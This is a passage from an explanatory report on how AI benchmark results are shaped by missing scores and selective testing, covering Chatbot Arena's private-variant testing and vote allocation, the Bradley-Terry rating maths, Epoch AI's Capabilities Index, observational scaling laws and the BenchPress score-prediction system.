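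An average error rate can also hide the mistakes that matter most to callers. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, tested systems on English workplace recordings full of phone numbers, file paths and other exact values. Whisper Large v3 and Parakeet v3 both had error rates near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.3% of the values and Parakeet 78.8%. In a Swahili service, the critical details would be a village name, an amount of money or the word "not". 林 recommends checking such details separately, using recordings that match the callers' speech, phones and surroundings.

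## How Chatbot Arena divided votes and private tests among developers

Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. Researchers from Berkeley and other universities launched the site in May 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. By 2025 it had collected over three million votes, and its rankings were influential enough that Baack and colleagues used them to choose which developers to study.

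A precise rating takes thousands of votes, and votes are limited, so Chatbot Arena's operators have to decide how to divide them among the models. They also let developers test unreleased models under code names and see the results privately. A developer can then release the version that scored best without disclosing the other versions' scores.

### From votes to ratings

Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also ranks players in sports and online games. Each AI model i has a strength βᵢ, and the chance that model i beats model j is

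P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, and then converts them to a more readable scale:

rating = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

On this scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their battles, ignoring ties. With a lead of 10 points it should win 51.4%.

Unlike a plain win rate, the rating accounts for the strength of a model's opponents. It also allows comparisons between models that have never been matched against each other. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time.

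Such predictions depend on battles that link the models. If old and new models never faced each other, the votes would not show which group was better. The formula uses only differences in strength, so adding 500 points to every new model would leave its predictions for the recorded battles unchanged. If the groups did meet but the new models won every time, a larger gap would always fit the votes better, so no finite gap would fit best. The ratings are unique only if, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. A handful of linking battles can meet this condition, but the gap between the groups remains very uncertain.

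### An outside audit

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used four kinds of data to examine how Chatbot Arena treated different developers. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The Logic, a Canadian news site, reported that Cohere's latest model ranked 19th at about that time. The paper discloses the connection and explains that the study began after Cohere noticed that one of its models was getting few battles.

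| Data | Size | Period | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of past battles, mostly public | About 1.8 million battles | April 2023 to January 2025 | Changes in the languages people used |
| Requests that the site sent to Cohere's models | 197,217 conversations | November 2024 to April 2025 | Repeated prompts |
| Past versions of the leaderboard | 14,300 records on 243 models | January 2024 to April 2025 | Battles per developer, removed models |
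| Battles the researchers started with a script | 5,864 battles | January to March 2025 | Private tests, how often each model appeared |

The operators remove private models from the data they publish, so only the script could find them. It prompted each model to identify itself and its developer. Based on the responses, 27 private models on the main leaderboard came from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that process images, for a total of 43. These tests took place shortly before Meta released Llama 4.

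Asking a model who made it is an imprecise way to identify its developer. Meta's true number of private models could be lower than 27, because seven of the models attributed to it gave a usable answer four times or fewer, and a model that another company had built on Llama might also name Meta. The number could also be higher, because some of the 14 private models that the researchers couldn't attribute to anyone may be Meta's.

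Meta then published one model, which took second place but was not the version people could download. Willison (2025) quotes the operators, who called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. They added the downloadable version to the site separately.

The researchers estimated each developer's share of the site's prompts from the number of battles its models had played. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models, which have more permissive licenses, received 8.9%.

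These figures compare two companies to dozens of models from many developers, which makes the gap between individual models look larger than it was. The remaining 119 models were proprietary and received 61.4% of the prompts, or about 0.52% each, compared with an average of 0.36% for an open-weight model and 0.22% for a fully open-source one. The average proprietary model therefore received less than 1.5 times as many prompts as the average open-weight model. Most of the concentration came from a few companies that had many models on the site and got a lot of battles for some of them.

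### Models that stopped getting battles

Of the 243 public models, 205 averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Singh and colleagues count these as removed, although some may have had few battles because the site favored newer models. The operators' official list of retired models had only 47 names, so at least 158 of the 205 were not on it.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" emphasizes that open models were more likely to be removed from Chatbot Arena, but the difference was fairly small. The Arena removed 80% of proprietary models, compared with 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models.

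Removing a model also removes indirect comparisons between the others. The researchers simulated 2,000 battles among seven invented models. The ratings ordered the models correctly when every pair could meet, but put four of the seven in the wrong place when many pairs could not. The simulation shows that this is a risk, but the paper does not show that Arena's real battles ever became too sparse to rank the models.

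A retired model can also end up with an outdated rating. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a multilingual model retired early would have missed the prompts that suited it best. In another simulation, model D beat model B only 10% of the time on one type of task but 80% of the time on a second type. When D was retired before the second type became common, it ranked too low, and the order of the remaining models also changed. More votes on the new tasks would not fix this unless they included D.

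### The best of 27 equally good variants

Even if Meta's 27 variants were all equally good, their measured ratings would differ by chance. For a model facing opponents of similar strength, the measurement error has a standard deviation of about 347 / √n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and 11 after 1,000.

The chance that one variant's error is less than two standard deviations above zero is 97.7%. The chance that this holds for all 27 is 0.977²⁷, or about 54%, so it is close to an even bet that at least one exceeds two. The expected error of the highest-rated of N variants is c × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the error and

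c = ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

Here φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For 27 variants, c is 2.0, so the highest-scoring one is expected to score 13 points above its true rating after 3,000 votes, or 22 points after 1,000. A 13-point gain raises the predicted win rate against an equally rated model from 50% to about 52%. That can be enough to pass several models where ratings are close together.

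Singh and colleagues use a simpler formula, σ√(2 ln N), which overstates the effect. For 50 variants and 3,000 votes, it gives 17.7 points, while the exact calculation gives 14.3.

In practice, variants also differ in quality. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of τ, their measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the highest of N measured ratings is expected to be c√(τ² + σ²) above the average. Of this lead, τ² / (τ² + σ²) is real and the rest is luck. The table uses 3,000 votes per variant and, for the last three columns, a τ of 20 points, a value the paper uses as an illustration.

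| Variants tested | Lead if all are equally good (all luck) | Lead if they truly differ | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 43 | 4 |

True differences between the variants make the total lead much larger but shrink the part due to luck, because the best-rated variant is then usually one of the best. The paper calls the whole lead a bias, which misleads readers who want to know how much voters like the published model, since its rating is only about four points too high.

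The full 42 points matter when comparing developers, though. If two companies produce equally good variants on average, but one tests 27 and submits the highest scorer while the other submits a single untested variant, the first is expected to lead by 42 points. Arena's voters would prefer its model, but the company used those voters' preferences to pick it, and it may not be the best of the 27 at anything else.

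The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how much their variants differ. In the paper's main simulation, testing 20 variants produces a gain of about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper gives a gain of 100 points for only ten variants. Both figures can't be right, because testing fewer variants can't produce a larger gain.

Singh and colleagues also tested multiple submissions on Chatbot Arena itself. They submitted the same Cohere image model twice, without telling the operators, and the copies got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which got 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Judging by the published margins of error, chance could easily explain the 17-point gap, as expected for identical models. The 38-point gap is about twice its standard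 error, so it probably reflects a real difference, but one pair of variants can't show how much variants usually differ.

### What a developer gains from more battles

More votes make a model's rating more precise. With 1,000 votes, the 95% margin of error is about 22 points either way, and with 10,000 it is about 7. Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks for each model, based on which models' margins of error overlap. A model with few votes has a wider margin, which overlaps with those of more neighbors, so its range of ranks is wider. Having few votes doesn't lower a model's rating on average, but it makes it harder for the developer to show that the model is better than those just below it.

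The researchers measured how unequal the sampling was by comparing each developer's highest daily rate, the largest share of one day's battles in which any one of its models appeared. Google and OpenAI both reached 34%, while the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI reached 3.4% and the startup Reka 3.3%. This measure exaggerates the gap because a company with more models has more chances of a high maximum, which is also why private testing inflates ratings. The script also collected only about 150 battles a day, so daily rates varied by chance. OpenAI's figure comes from 34 of 100 battles on 28 February 2025, the day after it released GPT-4.5, and Google's from a private model code-named "enigma", which appeared in 52 of 152 battles. Chance can't explain a tenfold difference, but the typical difference was smaller.

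Developers whose models appear in more battles also collect more data. A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt the site sends it. If another company hosts the model, the developer could request only 20% of the data from its battles. Private tests also give developers more data. When Cohere went from one variant to three for the study, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

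A developer with a large sample of one month's prompts already has some of the next month's prompts, because people often ask the same things. On average, a fifth of the prompts that Cohere received in a month were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

### Training on Arena data

To measure how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere base model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site's users. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and chose a winner.

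| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. Measured on 500 prompts, the gain is far too large to be luck. The researchers consider the estimate conservative because they did little to tune the training and believe that some companies have five to ten times as much Arena data as was used in the study.

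The operators replied to the paper that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the experiment does not measure gains on Arena itself. They are right that no human voted on these models. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models that developers had not trained for this comparison, and it could be weaker for models that had seen a lot of Arena data. The small model in the experiment also started at 23.5%, which left it more room to improve than a leading model would have.

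Singh and colleagues conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the gains were specific to Arena. The scores do rule out a general gain in exam knowledge. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so the model may also have become better at open-ended conversation outside Arena, which would be a real improvement. A second conversation test, with prompts from another source, would have distinguished between the two explanations. The experiment also can't show whether Google, OpenAI or any other developer trained on data it got from Arena.

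### The operators' reply

Arena answered the paper claim by claim. It disputed the size of the gain from private testing and said the 100-point figure depended on a spread between variants that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, slightly below the 14 in the table above for equally good variants. According to The Decoder, the researchers replied that assuming equally good variants is unrealistic. Both objections are sound, because the 100-point figure has no basis in Arena's data and the 11-point estimate leaves out the larger gain from choosing among variants that differ.

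The operators see that larger gain as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. They add that any luck in the rating disappears as new votes come in, which is true if the site keeps collecting votes after the release. If a model wins its place with 3,000 private votes and then gets 3,000 new ones, the expected error falls from 13 points to about 6, while the part of the lead that comes from real differences stays.

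The operators pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped. That doesn't contradict the researchers' point that a developer with two attempts can keep the one that scored higher by chance.

Arena also denied favoring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It counted nine private tests for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues found six for Cohere and say the company had run none before their study. They found none from academic labs and infer that only some developers knew they could test privately, but academic labs may also have had fewer unreleased models to test.

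The two sides disagreed about whether the practice was secret. In March 2024, the operators had published rules for testing unreleased models. But in their reply they promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests the existing rules had not made this clear.

Much of the dispute over open models came from differing definitions. Arena said that open models made up 40.9% of the total and that the paper's figure of 8.8% left out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena said its sampling was uneven because it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

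The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, keeps the main estimates. Its abstract attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" instead of naming Meta.

### The rules in late 2026

The paper made five recommendations. The table compares them with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's current policy.

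| Recommendation | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Developers get the results of private tests, and the public does not |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no limit except the site's capacity |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
| Give more battles to pairs with uncertain results | Public models "typically" have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
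| List every removed model | A public list of models retired from battles |

Developers can therefore still test many variants and publish only the best. They can also withdraw a private model before it has enough votes for a rating. But once testing of a public model begins, the operators will not stop it and will publish the score.

Arena has done more to address the part of a score that comes from luck. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 a model that went through private testing has carried a "preliminary" label until it has enough new votes after release. In its reply to the paper, Arena had planned this label only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel. The current policy doesn't specify how many new votes are required. It also addresses a problem like the one with Llama 4. A developer that wants a score published before a model's full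 release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if the models turn out to differ.

The sampling rules leave the operators a lot of discretion. The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave sampling new and leading models more often as an example of an adjustment, but the current version no longer includes it. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% can include a private one. Private models could then supply up to 40% of all the answers that visitors judge.

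In July 2025, Arena improved a weighting scheme that gives less weight to the kinds of battles that occur more often. According to Arena's policy, this keeps the scores unbiased however the site samples the models. Weighting can correct for an uneven mix of opponents, but it can't replace the missing votes, and Arena acknowledges that weighting widens the margins of error. It also can't correct for a developer's choice of which variant to release.

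In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary single-model chats into battles, and it has counted those votes since May. Arena found that voters in these chats favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier answers, so it added a term to the Bradley-Terry calculation to remove this effect.

The list of retired models dates from June 2025. In the *Chatbot Arena Policy* then in force, LMArena also promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, so that outsiders could reproduce it. In the current policy, the company commits only to releasing portions of its data. Under this policy, developers who test unreleased models also receive conversation data to help improve them, so private testing still gives them training material as well as a choice of scores.

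Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. If the developers it ranks are among the customers, Arena has a financial reason to keep private testing attractive to them.

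## How gaps distort averages, capability indices and trend lines

Missing scores can reverse a comparison even when every published score is accurate. Suppose two models have these results:

| Model | Easy test 1 | Easy test 2 | Hard test 1 | Hard test 2 | Average of published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 70 | | | 75 |
| Y | 85 | 75 | 40 | 30 | 57.5 |

Model Y beats model X on both of the tests they share, but X has the higher average because nobody published its scores on the hard tests. A developer could raise its model's rank on such averages just by not publishing scores on hard tests. The average published score can also fall over time while models improve, because developers replace easy tests with hard ones.

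The simplest remedy is to compare only the shared tests, where Y leads 80 to 75. That works for two models with enough tests in common, but in most pairs of models announced in 2025, at least one model had no score on even the most popular benchmark.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A better remedy is to estimate how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. The method comes from item response theory, which researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Qu and colleagues apply it to individual questions, because a plain average gives every question equal weight, however little it reveals about a model's ability. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, applies it to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

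expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that determines how sharply the benchmark separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Chatbot Arena's ratings use a curve of the same shape, with an opposing model in place of the benchmark.

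Two equally difficult benchmarks can differ in slope. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's scale. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on that scale should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

Software finds the values that best fit all the published scores. In the example of X and Y, setting every slope to 1 and X's ability to 0 gives Y an ability of about 0.30. The formula then predicts that X would score about 33 and 24 on the hard tests. That would bring X's average over all four tests to 52, below Y's 57.5.

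The hard tests contribute nothing to Y's lead in this calculation. Only Y took them, so the software can match any scores Y got on them by adjusting its estimates of their difficulty. They would help to compare X and Y only if other models had taken both the hard and the easy tests.

The method therefore depends on overlap between the tests that different models take. If one group of models had taken only old tests and another group only new ones, the scores could not show which group was better. The same is true of Chatbot Arena votes when no model in one group has been matched against a model in the other.

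Ho, Denain and colleagues introduced the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers 19.5% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. From these scores they estimated 253 quantities, with about five scores for each. They excluded models with three scores or fewer. When they loosened this rule, the overall results stayed the same, but more models had surprisingly high or low estimated abilities.

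Sparse data also makes estimates of benchmark difficulty less reliable. Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores are near the bottom of the curve, where it is almost flat. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are probably too high.

### What goes into the index

The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists them by where the scores come from.

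| Source of the scores | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own tests | 13 | GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified |
| Other organizations' leaderboards | 32 | Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-2, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| Developers' reports | 14 | MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag |

Epoch AI rates a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. A score of 2% could fit a wide range of abilities, because it shows only that the benchmark is far too hard for the model. Epoch AI also leaves out models released before 2023, because they have too few scores.

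Before applying these rules, Epoch AI adjusts the scores for random guessing, as Hugging Face did on the second Open LLM Leaderboard, and corrects for known errors in a benchmark. The first version of FrontierMath's three easier tiers had an error rate of 43%, so a model that scored 57% on it would get an adjusted score of 100%.

If a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, the index uses the highest. Epoch AI does this to capture the most each model can do. But the rule somewhat favors models tested in many settings, because they have more chances of a lucky result.

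Epoch AI prioritizes models that may be among the most capable, and its staff acknowledged at the index's launch that coverage of smaller models was "spottier". Just over half of the models in the 2025 paper met Epoch AI's criteria for a "notable" model, such as a training cost above $1 million or more than 5,000 citations. Most of the two million models on Hugging Face will never have the four scores needed for inclusion in the index. The index is therefore more useful for comparing leading models than for estimating how good a typical model is.

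According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the 2025 paper, and some DeepMind researchers helped write it. This creates a conflict of interest because the index includes Google's models, but Epoch AI owns the index and has published the code.

A single number also can't describe a model that is much better at some things than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photo was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may receive a low rating despite being very capable in its field. However, if a coding model has scores only on coding tests, its rating will reflect only its coding ability and can overstate its general ability.

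### When developers publish only their best results

The index corrects for which benchmarks a model took, but not for a developer choosing which results to publish after seeing them. Suppose a developer runs ten equally difficult benchmarks, gets results that scatter around the model's true ability with a standard deviation of 5 points, and publishes the best five.

If the scatter follows a normal distribution, the five highest of ten results are on average 1.54, 1.00, 0.66, 0.38 and 0.12 standard deviations above the true level. The mean of these is 0.74, and 0.74 × 5 is 3.7, so the published average is about 3.7 points too high. The effect depends on how many results the developer withholds:

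| Results published | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| All 10 | 0 |
| Best 8 of 10 | 1.6 points |
| Best 5 of 10 | 3.7 points |
| Best 5 of 20 | 6.1 points |

A standard deviation of 5 points may be too low. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, the root-mean-square difference between actual and predicted scores is about 10 points. At that level, publishing only the best five of ten scores would raise the average by 7.4 points.

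On benchmarks with slopes like those of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, an extra 3.7 points near the middle of the scale would raise a model's rating by 0.7 to 1.9 ECI points. The software calculates the rating without the five withheld results, so it treats the high scores as the result of ability.

Checking the published scores might not reveal the problem. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own runs, and most matched closely. But if the scatter comes from real strengths and weaknesses, a developer can publish five accurate scores and still give a misleading picture of the model by leaving out its five weak subjects.

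If every developer selected results in the same way, the software would underestimate the benchmarks' difficulty, but the estimated differences between models would stay roughly right. Those differences become distorted when some developers publish everything and others publish only their best results.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report. To limit the effect, it includes results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which it says are published regardless of the outcome. If half of a model's scores came from such sources and all scores were weighted equally, the 3.7-point error would fall to about 1.9 points. The remaining risk is mainly to older models, because 13 of the 14 benchmarks with developer-reported scores date from before 2023. Independent leaderboards reduce selection less if developers can decide whether to submit a model.

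Ho and colleagues also looked for signs of selection or of training aimed at particular tests. They split 19 benchmarks from 2024 or later into nine that at least one of eight major developers had reported and ten that none had. Models' estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. They equate this difference with a sixth of a year's progress, but at their estimate of 0.55 units a year, it is about 2.6 months, or more than a fifth of a year.

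The difference was not statistically significant, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which benchmark set the scale. This is only weak evidence that selection is rare, because a moderate effect would be hard to detect with 19 benchmarks. Another reason is that a benchmark counted as reported if one developer had announced a single score on it, even if most of its other scores came from independent tests.

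### How much the trend depends on the data

Ho and colleagues used the same method to estimate how fast AI is improving. They fitted a straight line to the abilities of only those models that were the most capable in the data when released. The slope was 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They then repeated the analysis with different data.

| Data | Progress per year | 95% interval |
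|---|---|---|
| 2023 onward, all benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| 2023 onward, some benchmarks dropped at random, 100 times | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.64 |
| All years, including about 100 earlier scores | 0.42 | 0.37 to 0.46 |

Dropping benchmarks at random made little difference, so the result does not depend on one or two unusual tests. But random removal imitates scores that are missing completely at random, so it can't show how the result would change if the collection included kinds of test it now lacks. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean toward subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, and any random subset will tend to lean the same way.

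Adding older models reduced the slope by about a quarter. Over three years, the lower rate gives a gain of 1.26 units instead of 1.65. The difference is about two thirds the size of the jump from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

The effect is easier to picture in terms of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that their ability estimates predicted time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). The median for single benchmarks was 0.62, and 20 of the 38 benchmarks had too few models in common with the time-horizon data to compare. By their conversion formula, 0.55 units a year means time horizons double about every 4.1 months, while 0.42 units a year means they double about every 5.4 months.

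The slower trend may reflect slower progress before 2023, or it may come from the sparse early data, which Ho and colleagues consider much less reliable. Even within the later data, a single straight line may hide a change in the rate. In the best fit with one bend, the rate of progress nearly doubles in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This suggests an acceleration, but their method also reported one 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. Anyone who quotes a single rate of progress should therefore say which years it covers.

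Inflated or missing scores can also distort the measured gap between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize more aggressively for benchmarks, so the gap "could be understated". For example, if the best open model's rating were 0.12 units too high and closed models were improving by 0.55 units a year, the open model would seem about 2.6 months closer to the closed models than it was. Missing scores can instead make the gap look too large, because the index would exclude the best open model if it had only three usable scores.

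### Predicting new models from old families

Before the ECI, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used public scores to predict how more powerful models would perform. An ordinary scaling law describes how performance improves with more training computation. It usually applies to one model family, because developers use different data and methods, so the same amount of computation can produce models of very different quality.

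Ruan and colleagues proposed that all families share the same few underlying abilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into ability:

ability ≈ θ_f × log(training computation) + ν_f

Each family f has its own values of θ_f and ν_f. A second formula, the same for all families, predicts a model's score on a more complex task from its abilities. Since the abilities come from ordinary benchmark scores, this formula also works for closed models whose training computation is secret.

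Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 models from 21 families and ran missing tests themselves where they could, which left less than 1% of the scores missing. They used only base models in the main analysis so that hundreds of fine-tuned versions of Llama couldn't dominate it. In their data, three underlying abilities accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* instead corrects for the base model by treating it as a confounder, a shared cause that can make separate abilities look related.

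For most of the tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama-2-7B, then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The predictions were accurate on four tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent", meaning models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly at a certain size. They were also more accurate than predictions based on training computation alone. In other tests, the formulas predicted how much models gain from writing out their reasoning, and how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. The agent result rests on very few cases, because GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the only held-out models on the two agent benchmarks.

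These tests mostly used small models to predict large ones, and the same family could be in both groups, as with Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B. Ruan and colleagues also published their predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The predictions held up reasonably well but were somewhat off for mathematics problems that models answered without writing out their reasoning. The newer models included Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, whose developers already had models in the original sample.

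Another experiment came closer to testing unfamiliar families. Ruan and colleagues refitted the formulas with only 12 of the 47 smaller models, keeping or dropping each family as a whole, and found much the same trends. But they chose the 12 using all the models' benchmark scores, so the dropped families were not completely new to the method.

Later work found limits. *Sloth* (2024) argues that a single scaling law typically fails to predict all language models accurately, and adds terms for each model family. Kearns tested the earlier method on benchmarks not used to fit it, rather than on new families, and found that it predicted scores less accurately than Kearns's own model, which treats size and ability separately and allows for errors in the scores. Kearns argues that the main "ability" in the earlier method is largely a stand-in for a model's size.

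The largest follow-up, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), estimates the score that 98% of fine-tuned models will not exceed, given the amount of computation used to train their base model. Zhang and colleagues divided the Open LLM Leaderboard's models into four periods, fitted a curve to each of the first three and checked each curve against the next period.

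On four of the six benchmarks, between 96% and 100% of the newer models scored at or below the curves, close to the intended 98%. On the hardest mathematics problems, too many newer models exceeded the curve, so predictions based on older models were too low. Computation explained only part of the curves' accuracy. Across all six benchmarks, they missed their target by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computation.

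Zhang and colleagues tested more than 2,000 additional models, including some from families released after the leaderboard closed, such as Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They caution that the true limit could be higher than their estimate if a family with few models in the data consistently does better with the same amount of computation.

They also tried testing only a subset of the available models, chosen to cover different amounts of training computation. This recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the testing budget, and with as little as 5% on some benchmarks. A small sample chosen this way was therefore almost as good for estimating these limits as the thousands of models that users happened to submit.

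## BenchPress, a system that predicts missing scores

BenchPress tries to predict a model's missing scores, whereas an index such as Epoch AI's works around them by giving each model a single rating. Zeng and Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research designed BenchPress for people who have a new model and don't want to pay for 40 evaluations. These users run a few, and BenchPress predicts the rest from patterns in a large table of public scores. Most of the models and benchmarks in that table are well known, which affects both what BenchPress can predict and how far anyone can check its predictions.

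### How models got into the table

The researchers started with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a few other widely discussed models from early 2026. They collected the scores in each model's announcement, system card, technical report and Hugging Face page. These documents usually compare the model with a few rivals, so the researchers added every rival to their list and searched its documents too, repeating this until they found no new models. Finally, they filled gaps with scores from six leaderboards and evaluation sites, including Epoch AI's and LMArena's.

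Survey researchers call this snowball sampling, and it tends to find people with many connections. Here, a little-known model got onto the list mainly by appearing in a comparison in the documents of a model already on it. Developers compare their models with ones that readers have heard of, so a good fine-tune by a hobbyist had little chance of being included.

The search produced the table of 188 models and 316 benchmarks that was 7.6% full. Merging different versions of the same model or benchmark left 181 models, 304 benchmarks and 4,177 scores. The researchers then removed every model with fewer than 15 scores and every benchmark with fewer than eight, and repeated this until everything left met both minimums. They also tried other minimums:

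| Minimum scores per model | Minimum scores per benchmark | Models | Benchmarks | Fill rate | Median prediction error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 181 | 304 | 7.6% | 4.92 |
| 15 (adopted) | 8 (adopted) | 84 | 133 | 23.3% | 4.63 |
| 15 | 12 | 61 | 81 | 36.7% | 3.92 |
| 15 | 16 | 53 | 53 | 47.6% | 3.83 |

The adopted filter removed more than half of the models and benchmarks but only 38% of the scores. Higher minimums would have made BenchPress look more accurate, so the researchers didn't choose these ones to exaggerate its accuracy.

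The benchmark list in Microsoft's released data, the *benchpress score matrix*, includes tests that are missing from the final table. Among them are a speech recognition test, a test of speech translation in 21 languages, an internal OpenAI test of software engineering, and several tests whose only listed source is the model card of ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0. Most were probably dropped because they had too few scores.

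Of the 84 remaining models, 54 come from four developers: OpenAI (20), Google (12), Anthropic (11) and Alibaba (11). Mistral, Cohere and ByteDance have one each. The average model has 31 scores, so even the least known models in the table are far better documented than almost any other model on Hugging Face.

By 26 August 2026, the table had grown to 283 models and 712 benchmarks, but its fill rate had fallen to 4.3%, or 15.0% after the same filter. Each new benchmark adds a column of empty cells, and few people go back to run it on old models.

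### Whose documents the scores come from

Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two seemingly conflicting accounts of where the scores came from. In describing their data collection, they attribute roughly half of the scores to sources other than the model's developer. In a figure caption, they attribute roughly four in five to "the model provider's own materials" and the rest to leaderboards and sites that gather scores.

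The two statements could both be true if the caption counts every document by an AI developer, whichever model the score describes. About 50% of the scores would then come from the model's own developer, 30% from rivals' comparison tables, and 20% from leaderboards and similar sites. Half of the scores would be third-party, and 80% would come from AI developers. This split is plausible because the search relied on comparison tables, and an example record in the paper labels its source only as an "official blog", without noting whose. But this reading contradicts the word "own" in the caption, so one of the two statements is badly worded, if not wrong.

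They might also describe different versions of the table, one before filtering and one after, but that is less likely. For this to explain the gap, about nine in ten of the removed scores would have to come from someone other than the model's developer, yet many of the removed benchmarks were ones that few developers reported. The released data gives a web address for every score, so anyone could settle this by counting.

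If the first explanation is right, only about a fifth of the scores come from anyone other than an AI developer. A company reporting a rival's scores has no reason to hide bad ones, but it chooses which tests to show and will prefer those on which its own model wins. When sources disagreed, the researchers also used the number from a release announcement over one from an independent leaderboard, though they acknowledge that developers' scores may be too high.

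### From known scores to a prediction

BenchPress handles scores in four steps.

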